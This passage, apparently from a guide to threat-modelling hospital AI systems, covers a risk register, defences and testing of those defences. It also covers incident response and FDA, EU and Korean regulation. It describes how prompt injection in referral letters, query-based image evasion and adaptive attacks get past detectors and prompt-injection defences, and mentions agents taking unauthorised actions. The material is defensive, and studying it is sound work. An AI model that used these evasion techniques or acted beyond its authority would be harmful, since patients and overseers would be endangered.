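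The library-flaw row covers a malformed film that crashes the triage software, leaving radiologists to read films in order of arrival. If an intruder used a library flaw to spread ransomware, the team would count the harm only in the ransomware row. A prompt injection succeeds only if the assistant follows the planted instruction and the doctor acts on the bad summary. At worst, image evasion causes less than one point of harm, because a radiologist reads the film the same day.

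The estimate for membership inference includes the small chance that the vendor trains on patients' notes despite saying it doesn't. The team gives each exposed patient far more weight here than in the vendor breach, because someone who runs this attack probably knows the patient and wants to use the answer. A criminal with 20,000 stolen records may never look at most of them.

### How far an estimate must move to change the order

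The library flaw and prompt injection are too close to rank with confidence. Raising the estimate for prompt injection by two-thirds would make them equal, and the team could easily be wrong by that much. If the team drew thousands of random values from the ranges, the library flaw would rank above prompt injection only about 62% of the time, while ransomware would rank above the vendor breach about 91% of the time.

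Ransomware scores ten times as high as the vendor breach, but either of two changes would close the gap. A drill might show that staff can work safely on paper, so that an outage would seriously affect about 30 patients instead of 300. Or the hospital might decide that exposing 50 patients' notes, not 500, is as bad as one serious delay. The second change involves no new facts about attackers, so the hospital's leaders should set this exchange rate openly instead of leaving it to the person who fills in the spreadsheet.

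Prompt injection would have to become about 17 times worse to match the vendor breach, which could happen in a single software update. If the vendor let the assistant send messages and change orders, one planted instruction might harm 16 patients instead of one. The team should recalculate this row before anyone turns on such a feature.

The estimate for image evasion would have to increase about 950-fold to match the vendor breach's. More attempts alone are unlikely to raise it that much, but a change in how the hospital uses the model could. Suppose the hospital let the model clear films as normal without a radiologist, and an intruder added a reusable pattern to every film. The model processes about 900 abnormal films a month. If the pattern hid serious disease in 300 patients before anyone noticed, the estimate for image evasion would match the vendor breach's.

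The estimated risk from membership inference would have to be about 30,000 times higher to match that of the vendor breach. If the vendor turned out to train on notes, the estimate might rise 20-fold, but membership inference would still rank last. A hospital that planned to publish a model trained on its own HIV patients' records would need a separate row with very different numbers.

The team also checks whether using averages instead of middle values would change the order. When a range is this lopsided, a few very bad possibilities pull the average above the middle value. Using averages would roughly double the figures in the first four rows, and would multiply the figure for image evasion by about four and the one for membership inference by about nine. The order would stay the same, but the increase is largest for the threats the team knows least about, so a rare threat with a very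 wide range could move up in another hospital's register.

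## Choosing defences and testing them

A hospital gets the most from defences that lower its largest risks or block several attacks at once. If better sign-in controls halved the chance that a ransomware attack on the example hospital succeeds, and a practised fallback cut the harm to a third, the team's middle estimate for ransomware would fall from 950 points of harm per century to about 160. A perfect defence against altered films would prevent 0.1 points per century. Ordinary security therefore comes first, and much of it also hinders attacks on the models.

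### Measures that block several attacks

A gang with a stolen password can't log in with it alone if the account also requires a second factor, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone. Attackers try to get around this by sending approval requests until a tired user accepts one, or by setting up a fake login page that passes the code on. Hardware keys resist both methods. But doctors log in many times a shift, and they may start sharing logins if the second factor is slow. The example hospital can require keys for administrators and remote access first, and let ward staff tap a badge.

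Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. If the example hospital moved its triage software from an administrator's account to a restricted one, a malicious film would probably disrupt only that software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide tells hospitals to list every account, key and certificate that an AI system uses, to replace them on a schedule, and never to run an AI system under a shared human login. Most of the work is finding out what each program needs. If an administrator removes a permission that a program uses only once a month, the fault may not appear for weeks.

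The triage server has to receive films from the PACS, send results to the reading list and connect to the supplier during repairs. A firewall can block all other connections, including those from office computers. The PACS can also require a digital certificate from each machine instead of trusting an approved name, and encrypt films on their way to the server. These changes keep most intruders from reaching the settings page, submitting test films or altering a patient's film in transit, but an attacker who controls the PACS can still send the triage server anything. Some old X-ray machines can't use certificates, so the hospital would need a small gateway in front of each one.

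The council wants logs to cover requests to a model and changes to its settings. The hospital should copy these logs to a separate machine, because intruders often delete the originals. It can then run a simple check for query attacks by matching every film that reaches the triage server to an examination in the radiology schedule. An attacker using the stolen service account would send hundreds of films that match no examination, or hundreds that match the same one. The check is useful only if somebody responds to its alerts, including at night.

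### Patching a regulated device

The hospital can update an office computer on the day a fix comes out, but the triage software is a regulated medical device, so the hospital normally has to wait for the supplier to build the fix into the product, test it and release it. An update can also change the model's results without anyone noticing at first. The council therefore recommends stricter approval for a retrained model than for a routine security fix.

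The example hospital asks its supplier to release security fixes separately from new models. If a release leaves the model file's hash unchanged and gives the same scores on the hospital's 250 public films, the hospital can install it within days. For a new model, the council suggests testing on recent local data and, where the risk justifies it, running the new version alongside the old one without showing clinicians the new version's results.

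Until a fix arrives, the hospital can make the GDCM flaw harder to trigger. Only a film with a malformed opening section triggers it, so a small program that doesn't use GDCM could rebuild that section of every film before it reaches the triage server. The hospital could also cap the triage software's memory and set aside any film that has crashed it twice, so that one bad film can't keep the service down.

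Discs from other hospitals need to be imported on a separate computer with no direct connection to the PACS. In Healthcare in Europe's report on radiology and ransomware, neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warns against loading discs and USB drives into hospital systems without a rigorous check. Each of these workarounds can fail, or can delay a film, so the hospital gives each one an owner and a review date.

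### Backups and working without the computers

Ransomware gangs look for backups and encrypt or delete them too, so at least one copy has to be offline or impossible to change. The triage server's backup should include the model file, the threshold and the other settings. The hospital also has to practise restoring it, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Restoring files would not solve every kind of extortion. At the radiology congress that AuntMinnieEurope covered, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno described a future attacker who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and demands payment for a list of what is still genuine. If the example hospital recorded a hash of every film on arrival and kept the hashes off the network, it could find the altered films itself. The hashes would not reveal films altered before arrival.

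The hospital also needs a way to work while its computers are down. In March 2021 someone at Ireland's Health Service Executive clicked on an email, and eight weeks later ransomware hit all 54 of the country's acute hospitals. A decryption key became available after a week. Meanwhile, junior radiologists bought external hard drives from electronics shops, and staff wrote reports by hand in triplicate.

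Losing only the triage model is much less serious, because radiologists can read films in order of arrival and ward doctors can phone about urgent ones. The council asks hospitals to estimate the effect of losing each AI system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. It also warns that staff who rely on a system for long enough may lose the skill to work without it.

### Limiting queries and hiding scores

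A limit on queries slows attacks that search for a misleading film or copy the model. If the example hospital's triage server accepted at most 300 films a day, twice its usual number, an attacker could submit about 150 of them. At that rate, the 401 queries of an average Square Attack would take nearly three days, and 10,000 queries would take over two months. A limit of ten films a minute would also allow an attacker only 20 queries in the two minutes before the server scores a particular film.

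An attacker can get around a daily query limit by spreading queries over several accounts, or cause an outage by using up the day's allowance. The hospital should therefore set a separate limit for each sender. During a major accident the number of real films may exceed the limit, so the server should pass the extra films to the reading list unscored and raise an alarm rather than reject them. A limit does not stop an attacker who practises on a stolen copy of the model.

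Hiding scores takes even less effort. It hinders evasion, membership inference and model extraction, though radiologists lose a way to tell a borderline film from an obvious one. Attackers can switch to a method that needs only the model's decisions, such as HopSkipJump, and use more queries.

Some defences keep the scores but change them slightly, for example by truncating them or adding noise. An attacker can adapt to some of these changes. If the server adds fresh random noise to each answer, averaging 100 answers for the same film cuts the noise to a tenth. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even leading methods that alter scores without changing the decision. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that truncation or noise easily stops attacks that rely on scores, which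 is too optimistic if the attacker adapts. Removing scores from accounts that don't need them is simpler and more reliable.

### Detecting related queries

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of queries and searching it for the runs of near-identical images that a query attack produces. A typical detector stores a short summary of each image and raises an alarm if a new summary is too similar to an earlier one. The service can then reject the query or close the account. One detector, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Similar methods can detect some attempts to copy a model.

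The attacker can adapt by making the films look less alike. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed such an attack on their own detector. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the size and direction of each change to keep the similarity just under the alarm threshold. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by exploiting its summaries, which can differ even when the images are similar. A stricter threshold catches more of these attempts but raises more false alarms, for example when an intensive-care patient has a very similar X-ray every morning.

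Lee and colleagues reduced false alarms by also examining the scores. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores are related over time. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary similar images to be independent. Their detector found all the attack sequences in their tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of ordinary ones, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. If the example hospital checked each day's films as one sequence, a 6% rate would mean about 22 false alarms a year. The real rate could be higher, because a patient's scores may also rise or fall steadily as their illness changes. Matching films to scheduled examinations would probably give the hospital a clearer signal for less work.

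### Training a model to resist altered images

In robust training, the developer repeatedly alters training images to mislead the model and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used a method that minimises:

error on the original image + β × difference between the predictions for the original and altered images

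A larger β makes the model steadier but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Mouton and colleagues set β to 5 and allowed each pixel to change by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. They trained ordinary and robust models on five medical image collections. Under attack, the ordinary models' accuracy fell to almost zero, while the robust models kept accuracies between 57% and 74%. On unaltered images, robust training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

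The robust models usually did better on images the researchers had blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. The table shows the two collections with the largest losses on normal images. Accuracy is averaged across the classes.

| Collection | Model | Normal images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
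| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the losses could be different for full-size X-rays. If a robust triage model lost even two percentage points of accuracy, the example hospital would get about 1,100 extra mistakes a year. The more generous of the earlier break-even examples allowed only about 470. A robust model would make more sense for a telemedicine service that accepts patients' own photographs, particularly if the photographs vary in quality.

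*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that robust training doesn't carry over well from one type of alteration to another, so an attacker can switch to a type the training did not cover. It also describes randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This mathematically guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. But that size is typically so small that an attacker can exceed it without people seeing the alteration.

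### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, which makes membership inference and the extraction of training data harder. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

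The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on every model update and then adds random noise.

The definition limits any membership test to a true-positive rate of at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. If ε is 0.29, a test that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 1.3% of those in it. If ε is 7.89, e^ε is about 2,700, and the formal limit at the same false-positive rate is almost 100%. Real attacks usually do much worse than the limit allows, but the formal guarantee at that setting is weak.

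In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) measured how private training affects diagnostic accuracy on chest X-rays. They trained models on 153,502 X-rays and tested them for eight diagnoses on another 39,809. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a model scores an X-ray with a finding higher than one without it.

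| Privacy setting | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 89.71% |
| ε = 7.89 | 87.36% |
| ε = 0.29 | 83.13% |

Performance tended to fall more for harder diagnoses. At ε = 7.89, the AUC for congestion fell by 3.82 points, compared with 1.55 for fluid around the right lung. The models had first been trained on about 210,000 public X-rays, and a hospital without such a collection might lose more accuracy. The privacy guarantee applies to each X-ray, not each patient, so patients with several X-rays get weaker protection.

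*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found a similar pattern. Performance often remained clinically acceptable with ε near 10, particularly for images, but often fell substantially with ε near 1. In one study of tabular data, the AUC fell from about 98% to 70% at ε = 1. Few studies examined fairness, and several of those that did found wider gaps between patient groups.

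An attacker can't defeat differential privacy's guarantee with cleverer queries, but can still steal the original records. Differential privacy also has to be part of training, so nobody can add it to a finished model. The example hospital trains no models, so it can't use the method itself.

### Limiting what an agent may do after reading outside text

A hospital can let an agent read a referral letter but stop it from acting on the letter without approval. The council's guide requires a person to approve any clinical order, message to a patient, billing submission, change to a patient's record or action that is hard to reverse. For the most critical systems, a person approves each of these actions separately. The hospital also needs a way to stop an agent partway through a task and hold its remaining actions for review.

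These limits reduce the harm from a prompt injection even when the model follows the planted instruction. They take up clinicians' time, and a busy doctor may still approve a harmful order. A hospital can reduce the number of approvals by letting one model read the letter and return only fixed fields, such as a drug from an approved list, a dose and a date. The agent that acts on these fields never sees the letter, but an attacker can still put false values in the fields.

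Other defences try to detect the injection. *AttriGuard* (2026) weakens the instructions in outside text to help determine whether that text is causing an agent's action. Attackers who adapted to this defence and had up to 200 attempts per task succeeded on 6.56% of tasks with one model and 9.84% with another. Raising the limit to 500 on the first model did not help them. The defence is weaker when the attacker's goal fits the user's request. For example, if a doctor tells an agent to follow the instructions in a letter, a malicious instruction in the letter looks like part of the task.

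*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a defence for systems in which several medical agents discuss a case. The defence separates a patient's findings from diagnoses, recommendations and instructions, and checks each of these against the findings alone. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it cut the attack success rate to between 4% and 7% without lowering accuracy on unattacked cases. It also remained effective when the attackers adapted to it. An attacker who forged a laboratory result might have more success, because the defence relies on the findings being true.

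### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many defences look strong only because they were tested against attacks not designed to beat them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference, all meant to protect against altered images. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

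Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it to choose how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, alter the image, and then check the result with the rounding in place. The model is as easy to mislead as it was before the defence was added, even though the standard attack fails.

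Peer reviewers were still missing the same mistake six years later. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of another defence's test code, which reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to zero. Its designers revised it three times, and Carlini broke each version with another tiny change. The original results contained warning signs. In one test, the model was more accurate under attack than without one. In another, it kept about 93% accuracy against changes large enough to turn any picture solid grey. A hospital can look for similar oddities in a vendor's test report without understanding how the defence works.

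Language-model defences have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most. Two of the defences were simple prompting methods: Spotlighting, which marks part of the text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept rewording its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

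Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attack would need. A patient writing to the example hospital has fewer resources and can't see the summary that their message produces. But they might be able to practise on a similar product, and AI agents can reword the message for them. The hospital should therefore treat the attack success rate a vendor reports from a fixed list of attacks as the lowest rate an attacker is likely to achieve.

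### Four tests and their pass criteria

The hospital sets the pass criteria before each test, so nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The numbers in the table are the example hospital's own choices.

| Test | What the testers have | The hospital passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A staff login, an office computer and ten days | They can't change the threshold, copy the model or reach the backups, and security staff notice them within a day |
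| Query-abuse test | A view-only login, then the PACS's service account, with a description of the limits and alarms | An alarm sounds before the 100th test film, and none of 50 flagged films loses its flag |
| Prompt-injection test | 60 invented patients, a description of the defences and up to 200 attempts per patient | The planted instruction removes a drug from no more than three patients' summaries |
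| Downtime exercise | Authority to switch off the triage server and make staff work on paper for four hours | Radiologists reach ten planted urgent films within an hour, and engineers restore the server within eight |

The prompt-injection test follows the design in *RATION* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents can access. Its attackers know the user's request, the available tools and how the defence works, and they can revise their text after each of up to 200 runs. If the attack works on three of the 60 patients, the true share of vulnerable records could still be as high as about 14%. The hospital would set a stricter rule for an agent, which would fail the test if even one forbidden action went through.

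The query-abuse test should also include a month of ordinary films to count false alarms. If the alarm sounds every day, staff will start to ignore it. The council recommends repeating tests of high-risk AI systems at least once a year and after any major change to the model.

A downtime exercise should involve more than the IT department. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, reports gaps in coordination between cyber and physical security teams and recommends joint exercises. At the example hospital, an exercise might reveal that nobody on the night shift can open the server room when the electronic locks fail.

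### Do clinicians catch wrong results?

The example hospital accepts the risk of altered films partly because a radiologist reads every one. This safeguard works only if radiologists find the disease when the model has missed it. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have evidence against it. This tendency, called automation bias, affects experienced doctors as well as trainees. The earlier study of three interns did not measure automation bias.

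A clinician's chance of catching a mistake also depends on what else they look at. A radiologist who examines an unflagged film has the evidence needed to find a collapsed lung, but a doctor who reads a summary without opening the notes cannot tell that a drug is missing. Speakers at the congress that AuntMinnieEurope covered also feared that relying on AI would erode the skills needed to catch its errors, but they offered no measurements.

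The hospital can measure how often its own doctors catch errors in summaries. Suppose volunteer doctors review 40 summaries of invented patients during otherwise normal work, knowing that some may be wrong but not how many. Twenty contain a serious error, such as a missing blood thinner. The other 20 are correct, so that a doctor can't get a perfect score by rejecting every summary. If the doctors catch 12 of the 20 errors, the measured rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The rate on real patients may be lower, because the volunteers know they are in a test.

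If doctors catch 60% of the bad summaries, the other 40% could still affect care. The hospital could then have the assistant show the source note beside each drug and list separately any drug in the EHR's medicine list that the summary omits. An ordinary program can make that comparison, so a planted instruction can't switch it off. The comparison will miss a drug that appears only in an old letter. The hospital can repeat the test with the new display to see whether doctors catch more errors.

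### Responding to an incident

The council's guide divides the response to an AI incident into five steps. Suppose an intruder has raised the example hospital's triage threshold from 0.10 to 0.60.

1. **Detection.** A radiologist reports several obvious collapsed lungs without a flag. Other warnings could come from monitoring software, vendors, patients' complaints or a sudden rise in how often clinicians overrule the model.
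2. **Triage and assessment.** The team works out which patients and decisions the incident affected, when it began and whether it is continuing. The log shows that the threshold changed four days ago, so the server has scored about 600 films since then. The team starts with those that scored between 0.10 and 0.60, because they lost their flags. It also checks whether the hospital has to notify regulators or patients.
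3. **Containment.** Radiologists go back to reading films in order of arrival. The team copies the model, settings and logs before repairing anything, then replaces any passwords and keys the intruder may have used. It also tells the supplier, whose other customers may be at risk.
4. **Recovery.** The team finds and closes the route the intruder used. Before switching the model back on, it tests the model against the original benchmarks and on films from the four days. Doctors check whether any patient whose film waited too long needs further care.
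5. **Post-incident review.** The team asks why nobody noticed for four days and adds an alarm for any change to the threshold.

If someone had planted an instruction in a referral letter, the team would have to find every summary the assistant wrote after reading the letter, including any doctors had saved in the EHR.

The guide's template puts the security director in charge and names a separate lead for clinical safety. It recommends holding a discussion exercise at least once a year and covering each of six kinds of AI incident at least every two years. A hospital that holds one exercise a year therefore has to cover an average of three kinds in each.

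### The example hospital's first quarter and first year

The team does cheap configuration changes first, followed by work that needs suppliers, money or clinicians' time.

| When | Action | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Require hardware keys for administrators and remote access | Ransomware, stolen vendor logins |
| First quarter | Block office computers from the triage server and run its software under a restricted account | Ransomware, library flaws |
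| First quarter | Keep the supplier's repair connection closed until needed, with a separate login for each engineer | An intruder at the supplier |
| First quarter | Hide exact scores from view-only accounts and match films to examinations | Query attacks |
| First quarter | Restore the triage server from an offline backup and practise four hours on paper | Any outage |
| First quarter | Rebuild the opening section of each film until the supplier fixes GDCM | Library flaws |
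| By month six | Give each X-ray machine a certificate or a gateway | Forged and altered films |
| By month six | Run the prompt-injection test and measure how many wrong summaries doctors catch | Prompt injection, model errors |
| By month nine | Run the penetration and query-abuse tests | Ransomware, query attacks |
| By month twelve | Hold a full downtime exercise with wards, radiology and building security | Ransomware |
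| By month twelve | Repeat any test the hospital failed, after repairs | The threat concerned |

The certificates come after the first quarter because engineers have to visit every X-ray machine, and a mistake could stop films from reaching the PACS. The prompt-injection test also needs the vendor's agreement. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still write wrong summaries itself and measure how often doctors catch them.

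The hospital doesn't buy a robust triage model or a related-query detector this year. It would reconsider the robust model if it planned to let the software clear normal films without a radiologist. If the note assistant gains the ability to send messages or write orders, the hospital keeps that ability switched off until the vendor has added approval steps and the assistant has passed the stricter test for agents.

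## Judging whether a threat model is adequate

The example hospital now has a map, a list of attackers, a ranked register and a year's plan of defences and tests. Before the hospital relies on them, someone who didn't write them should judge whether they are good enough. A regulator reviewing the triage product, or a hospital deciding whether to buy it, also has to judge the supplier's threat model. A reviewer can check whether a threat model's assumptions are true and whether its decisions have led to any work, but can't confirm that it lists every possible attack.

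### What the FDA asks of device makers

The main US document is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a 2025 version on 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA recommends that applications to sell a device include a threat model covering everything the device connects to, such as hospital networks and update servers. The threat model should set out the risks, the measures against them and its assumptions. It should also cover risks from the device's supply chain, maintenance and retirement.

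The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay anything sent over it. A buyer can compare this with what the supplier assumed. If the triage supplier assumed that only the PACS could send films to its server, its threat model would not have fitted the example hospital, where the PACS accepted films from any computer that gave an approved name.

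Makers should also show how an attack could harm many patients at once. For the triage product, this includes an attacker changing the threshold, which would affect every film the server scores until someone notices.

Section 524B of the US device law imposes binding duties on makers of "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect, even if its maker never intended it to. Since 29 March 2023, makers applying to sell such devices have had to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities as well as the software bill of materials. They must release routine fixes on a regular cycle, and fixes for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. A product authorised before that date may never have gone through this review if its maker has not needed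 to file a new application since.

The FDA also recommends that makers track the share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, how long each fix takes, and how long the fix then takes to reach devices in use. A hospital can ask for the same figures. If the triage supplier takes 40 days on average to release a fix and its customers take another 90 to install it, a known flaw stays open for about 130 days, and the hospital needs a workaround for that long.

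The FDA treats likelihood differently from the example hospital's register. It holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a security incident from past data or modelling, so manufacturers should instead assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. This is too strong for known software flaws, since EPSS makes useful estimates from past data, but it is a fair warning about new attacks on a single product. A reviewer can accept the hospital's wide ranges as a way to order its work, but nobody has the evidence to support a figure as precise as a 2.3% chance of image evasion next year.

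### Drafts and proposals

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names threats such as data poisoning, model inversion and model theft, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA had placed the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it had become a top priority for the next 12 months. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, and published a discussion paper in August to collect comments (FDA, 2026).

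The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient information, applies to hospitals and to vendors that handle such information for them. The US health department proposed extensive changes to the rule in January 2025 but has not adopted them. It had planned to finish in May 2026. In July it moved the proposal from the "final rule stage" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes*, 2026) to "long-term action" and projected a final decision for July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). The new date is an estimate, and organisations must follow the existing rule in the meantime (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). A reviewer shouldn't fail the example hospital for lacking something that appears only in the proposal, though the hospital may still want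 it.

### Tools outside device regulation

Whether device law covers software depends on its purpose. The triage model is a medical device because it helps find disease. Software that only books appointments or prepares bills normally falls outside device law. The note assistant's status is less clear. It may fall outside device law if it only condenses notes, but it may be covered if it recommends treatment. The example hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether the assistant is a device, and why.

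Models that hospitals build for themselves are also contentious. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

If device law does not cover a tool, the hospital may be the only organisation other than the vendor that examines its threat model. Even some regulated devices get little scrutiny, because low-risk ones can often go on sale after a simple registration.

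### How Korea, the United States and the European Union differ

Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared ten laws and guidance documents: two from Korea, four from the United States and four from the European Union. They read the documents independently and settled their differences by discussion. They recorded how each one defined cybersecurity, what makers had to show before selling a device, and what happened afterwards. All three regulatory systems aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but in different ways.

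| | Korea | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | A checklist, with a written reason for any item that doesn't apply | Records from the maker's design and quality processes | Proof that the device meets general safety requirements |
| Threats specific to AI | The cybersecurity guideline mentions "AI security" without listing threats; a separate one covers hazards of generative AI | Draft guidance names poisoning, evasion, model inversion and model theft | Guidance calls for robust cybersecurity in high-risk medical AI |
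| Reporting a cyber incident that harmed no patient | Makers must report intrusions that affect a digital device's safety or performance | Voluntary | Voluntary for the device, though another law may require the organisation to report |

The EU's requirements come from two device regulations, one for medical devices in general and one for laboratory tests. A 2019 guidance document explains what they mean for cybersecurity. Makers may also have duties under the EU's data protection law, its network security directive and the AI Act. An official 2025 document explains how the AI Act fits with the device regulations, but a reviewer should check the maker's evidence against the Act itself, particularly Article 15. The reviewer should also confirm which duties already apply to the product.

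Jung and Son's main criticism is that all three systems rely on ISO 14971, a safety standard that concentrates on harm to patients. The analysis can therefore omit a threat to data or to a hospital's services if nobody can link it to an injury. At the example hospital, the theft of 2,000 films from the forgotten test server would expose patients' information without affecting anyone's treatment. The criticism applies less to the FDA, which recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety one. Regulators also sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In 2019 the FDA and Medtronic warned about insulin pumps that an attacker could reprogram by radio, although they knew of no injuries.

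The comparison covers documents available by 7 March 2026. Jung and Son interviewed no regulators or makers and had no data on incidents, so they can't say which system works best.

### The template in the council's guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council includes a one-page threat-model template as Appendix M of its governance guide. The hospital first describes the system, including its data, outputs and outside dependencies. It then rates eight threats:

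- training data poisoning
- evasion
- model inversion
- direct prompt injection
- indirect prompt injection
- model extraction
- supply chain compromise
- excessive agency, meaning an agent that takes actions nobody authorised

For each threat, the template gives a healthcare example and leaves space for the likelihood, impact, defences and remaining risk. Most rows also have a reference number from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. At the end, a committee, security lead or clinical lead approves and dates the document.

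The template is a good reminder of attacks that an ordinary security review would miss. But it has no row for ransomware or for flaws in ordinary software, so used alone it would leave out the example hospital's largest risk. It also has no row for membership inference. The guide covers vulnerability management elsewhere, and a hospital can combine that section with the template, but someone who downloads only the template may not know the section exists.

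The template has no column for the attacker or for the access they start with. Without these, two people can rate the same threat differently and both be right. One might rate evasion "high" because they imagine an intruder with the PACS's service account, while the other rates it "low" because they imagine a patient. The template also has no column for each threat's owner or the date of the next review. The example hospital adds these four columns and fills them in for indirect prompt injection as follows.

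| Added column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A patient, or someone using a referring clinic's account |
| Starting access | Can write text that the assistant reads, but can't see the summary |
| Owner | The clinical informatics manager, by name |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or before the assistant gains any new ability |

The template also asks for the system's risk tier, which the hospital works out with a scoring sheet in Appendix F. The sheet gives 0 to 3 points each for patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of the data and risk of bias. A total of 9 to 12 is "high" and anything above that is "critical". None of the five scores depends on how easily an attacker can reach the system. If the hospital stopped the note assistant from reading letters and portal messages from outside, it would close the assistant's main route for prompt injection, but the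 score would stay the same. The tier is a reasonable guide to how closely to examine a system, but it can't replace the ratings of individual threats.

### Questions to ask before accepting a threat model

Eight questions can help a reviewer judge whether a threat model is adequate. The answers below are from the example hospital, on a good day and a bad day.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
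|---|---|---|
| What does the map include? | Both triage servers, the supplier's remote connection, and the model company behind the assistant's vendor | "The AI server and the cloud" |
| What can each attacker do at the start? | The ransomware gang has one staff password and can reach an office computer | "Hackers could get in" |
| Why is the top threat above the bottom one? | A ransomware outage could delay care for hundreds of patients, while membership inference would probably expose one at most | "We rated all of them medium" |
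| Why did you accept this risk? | A radiologist reads every film the same day, and here are last month's reading times | "The network is secure" |
| How do you know this defence works? | Testers with a staff login failed to change the threshold, and here is their report | "The vendor is certified" |
| Who is responsible for this threat? | The imaging systems manager, who can describe the current workaround for the GDCM flaw | "IT" |
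| What don't you know? | How long the model company keeps patients' notes; we have asked the vendor | "Nothing significant" |
| When will you look at this again? | On 1 June 2027, or before the assistant gets any new ability | "Periodically" |

Equal ratings for every threat are a serious warning sign because they give the hospital no reason to do one piece of work before another. They often mean that someone filled in a form without discussing it. Two threats can still deserve the same rating. For example, the hospital's estimates for the library flaw and prompt injection are too close to separate, and a good ranking would show them as tied.

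The reviewer should also follow one threat from beginning to end. For the changed threshold, that means finding the settings page on the map, the attacker who could reach it, the firewall rule that blocks office computers, and the result of the test. The reviewer then asks the owner to show the rule on the live system. If the rule is missing, the document doesn't match the hospital's actual system, even if its answers to the other questions are good.

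A short threat model can be adequate. The FDA expects less documentation for an unconnected thermometer than for one that controls another device. At the example hospital, a tool that drafts the canteen menu might need only half a page.

Some faults, such as an unexplained gap in the map or a major threat without an owner, should stop approval until the hospital corrects them. Others can be corrected after approval. For example, if the hospital hasn't yet run the prompt-injection test, the reviewer can approve the current assistant, which has no tools, on condition that the hospital runs the test by month six.

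### Changes that should reopen the threat model

The FDA recommends that makers update their threat models when they learn of new threats, vulnerabilities, assets or harmful effects. A hospital also has to watch for changes in how its staff use a product, which the maker may never hear about. The hospital usually needs to reconsider only the entries in the threat model that a change affects.

| Change at the example hospital | What to reconsider |
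|---|---|
| The triage model starts clearing normal films without a radiologist | Altered films, backdoors and changes to the threshold |
| The assistant gains a tool or reads a new kind of document | Prompt injection, and everything the tool can reach |
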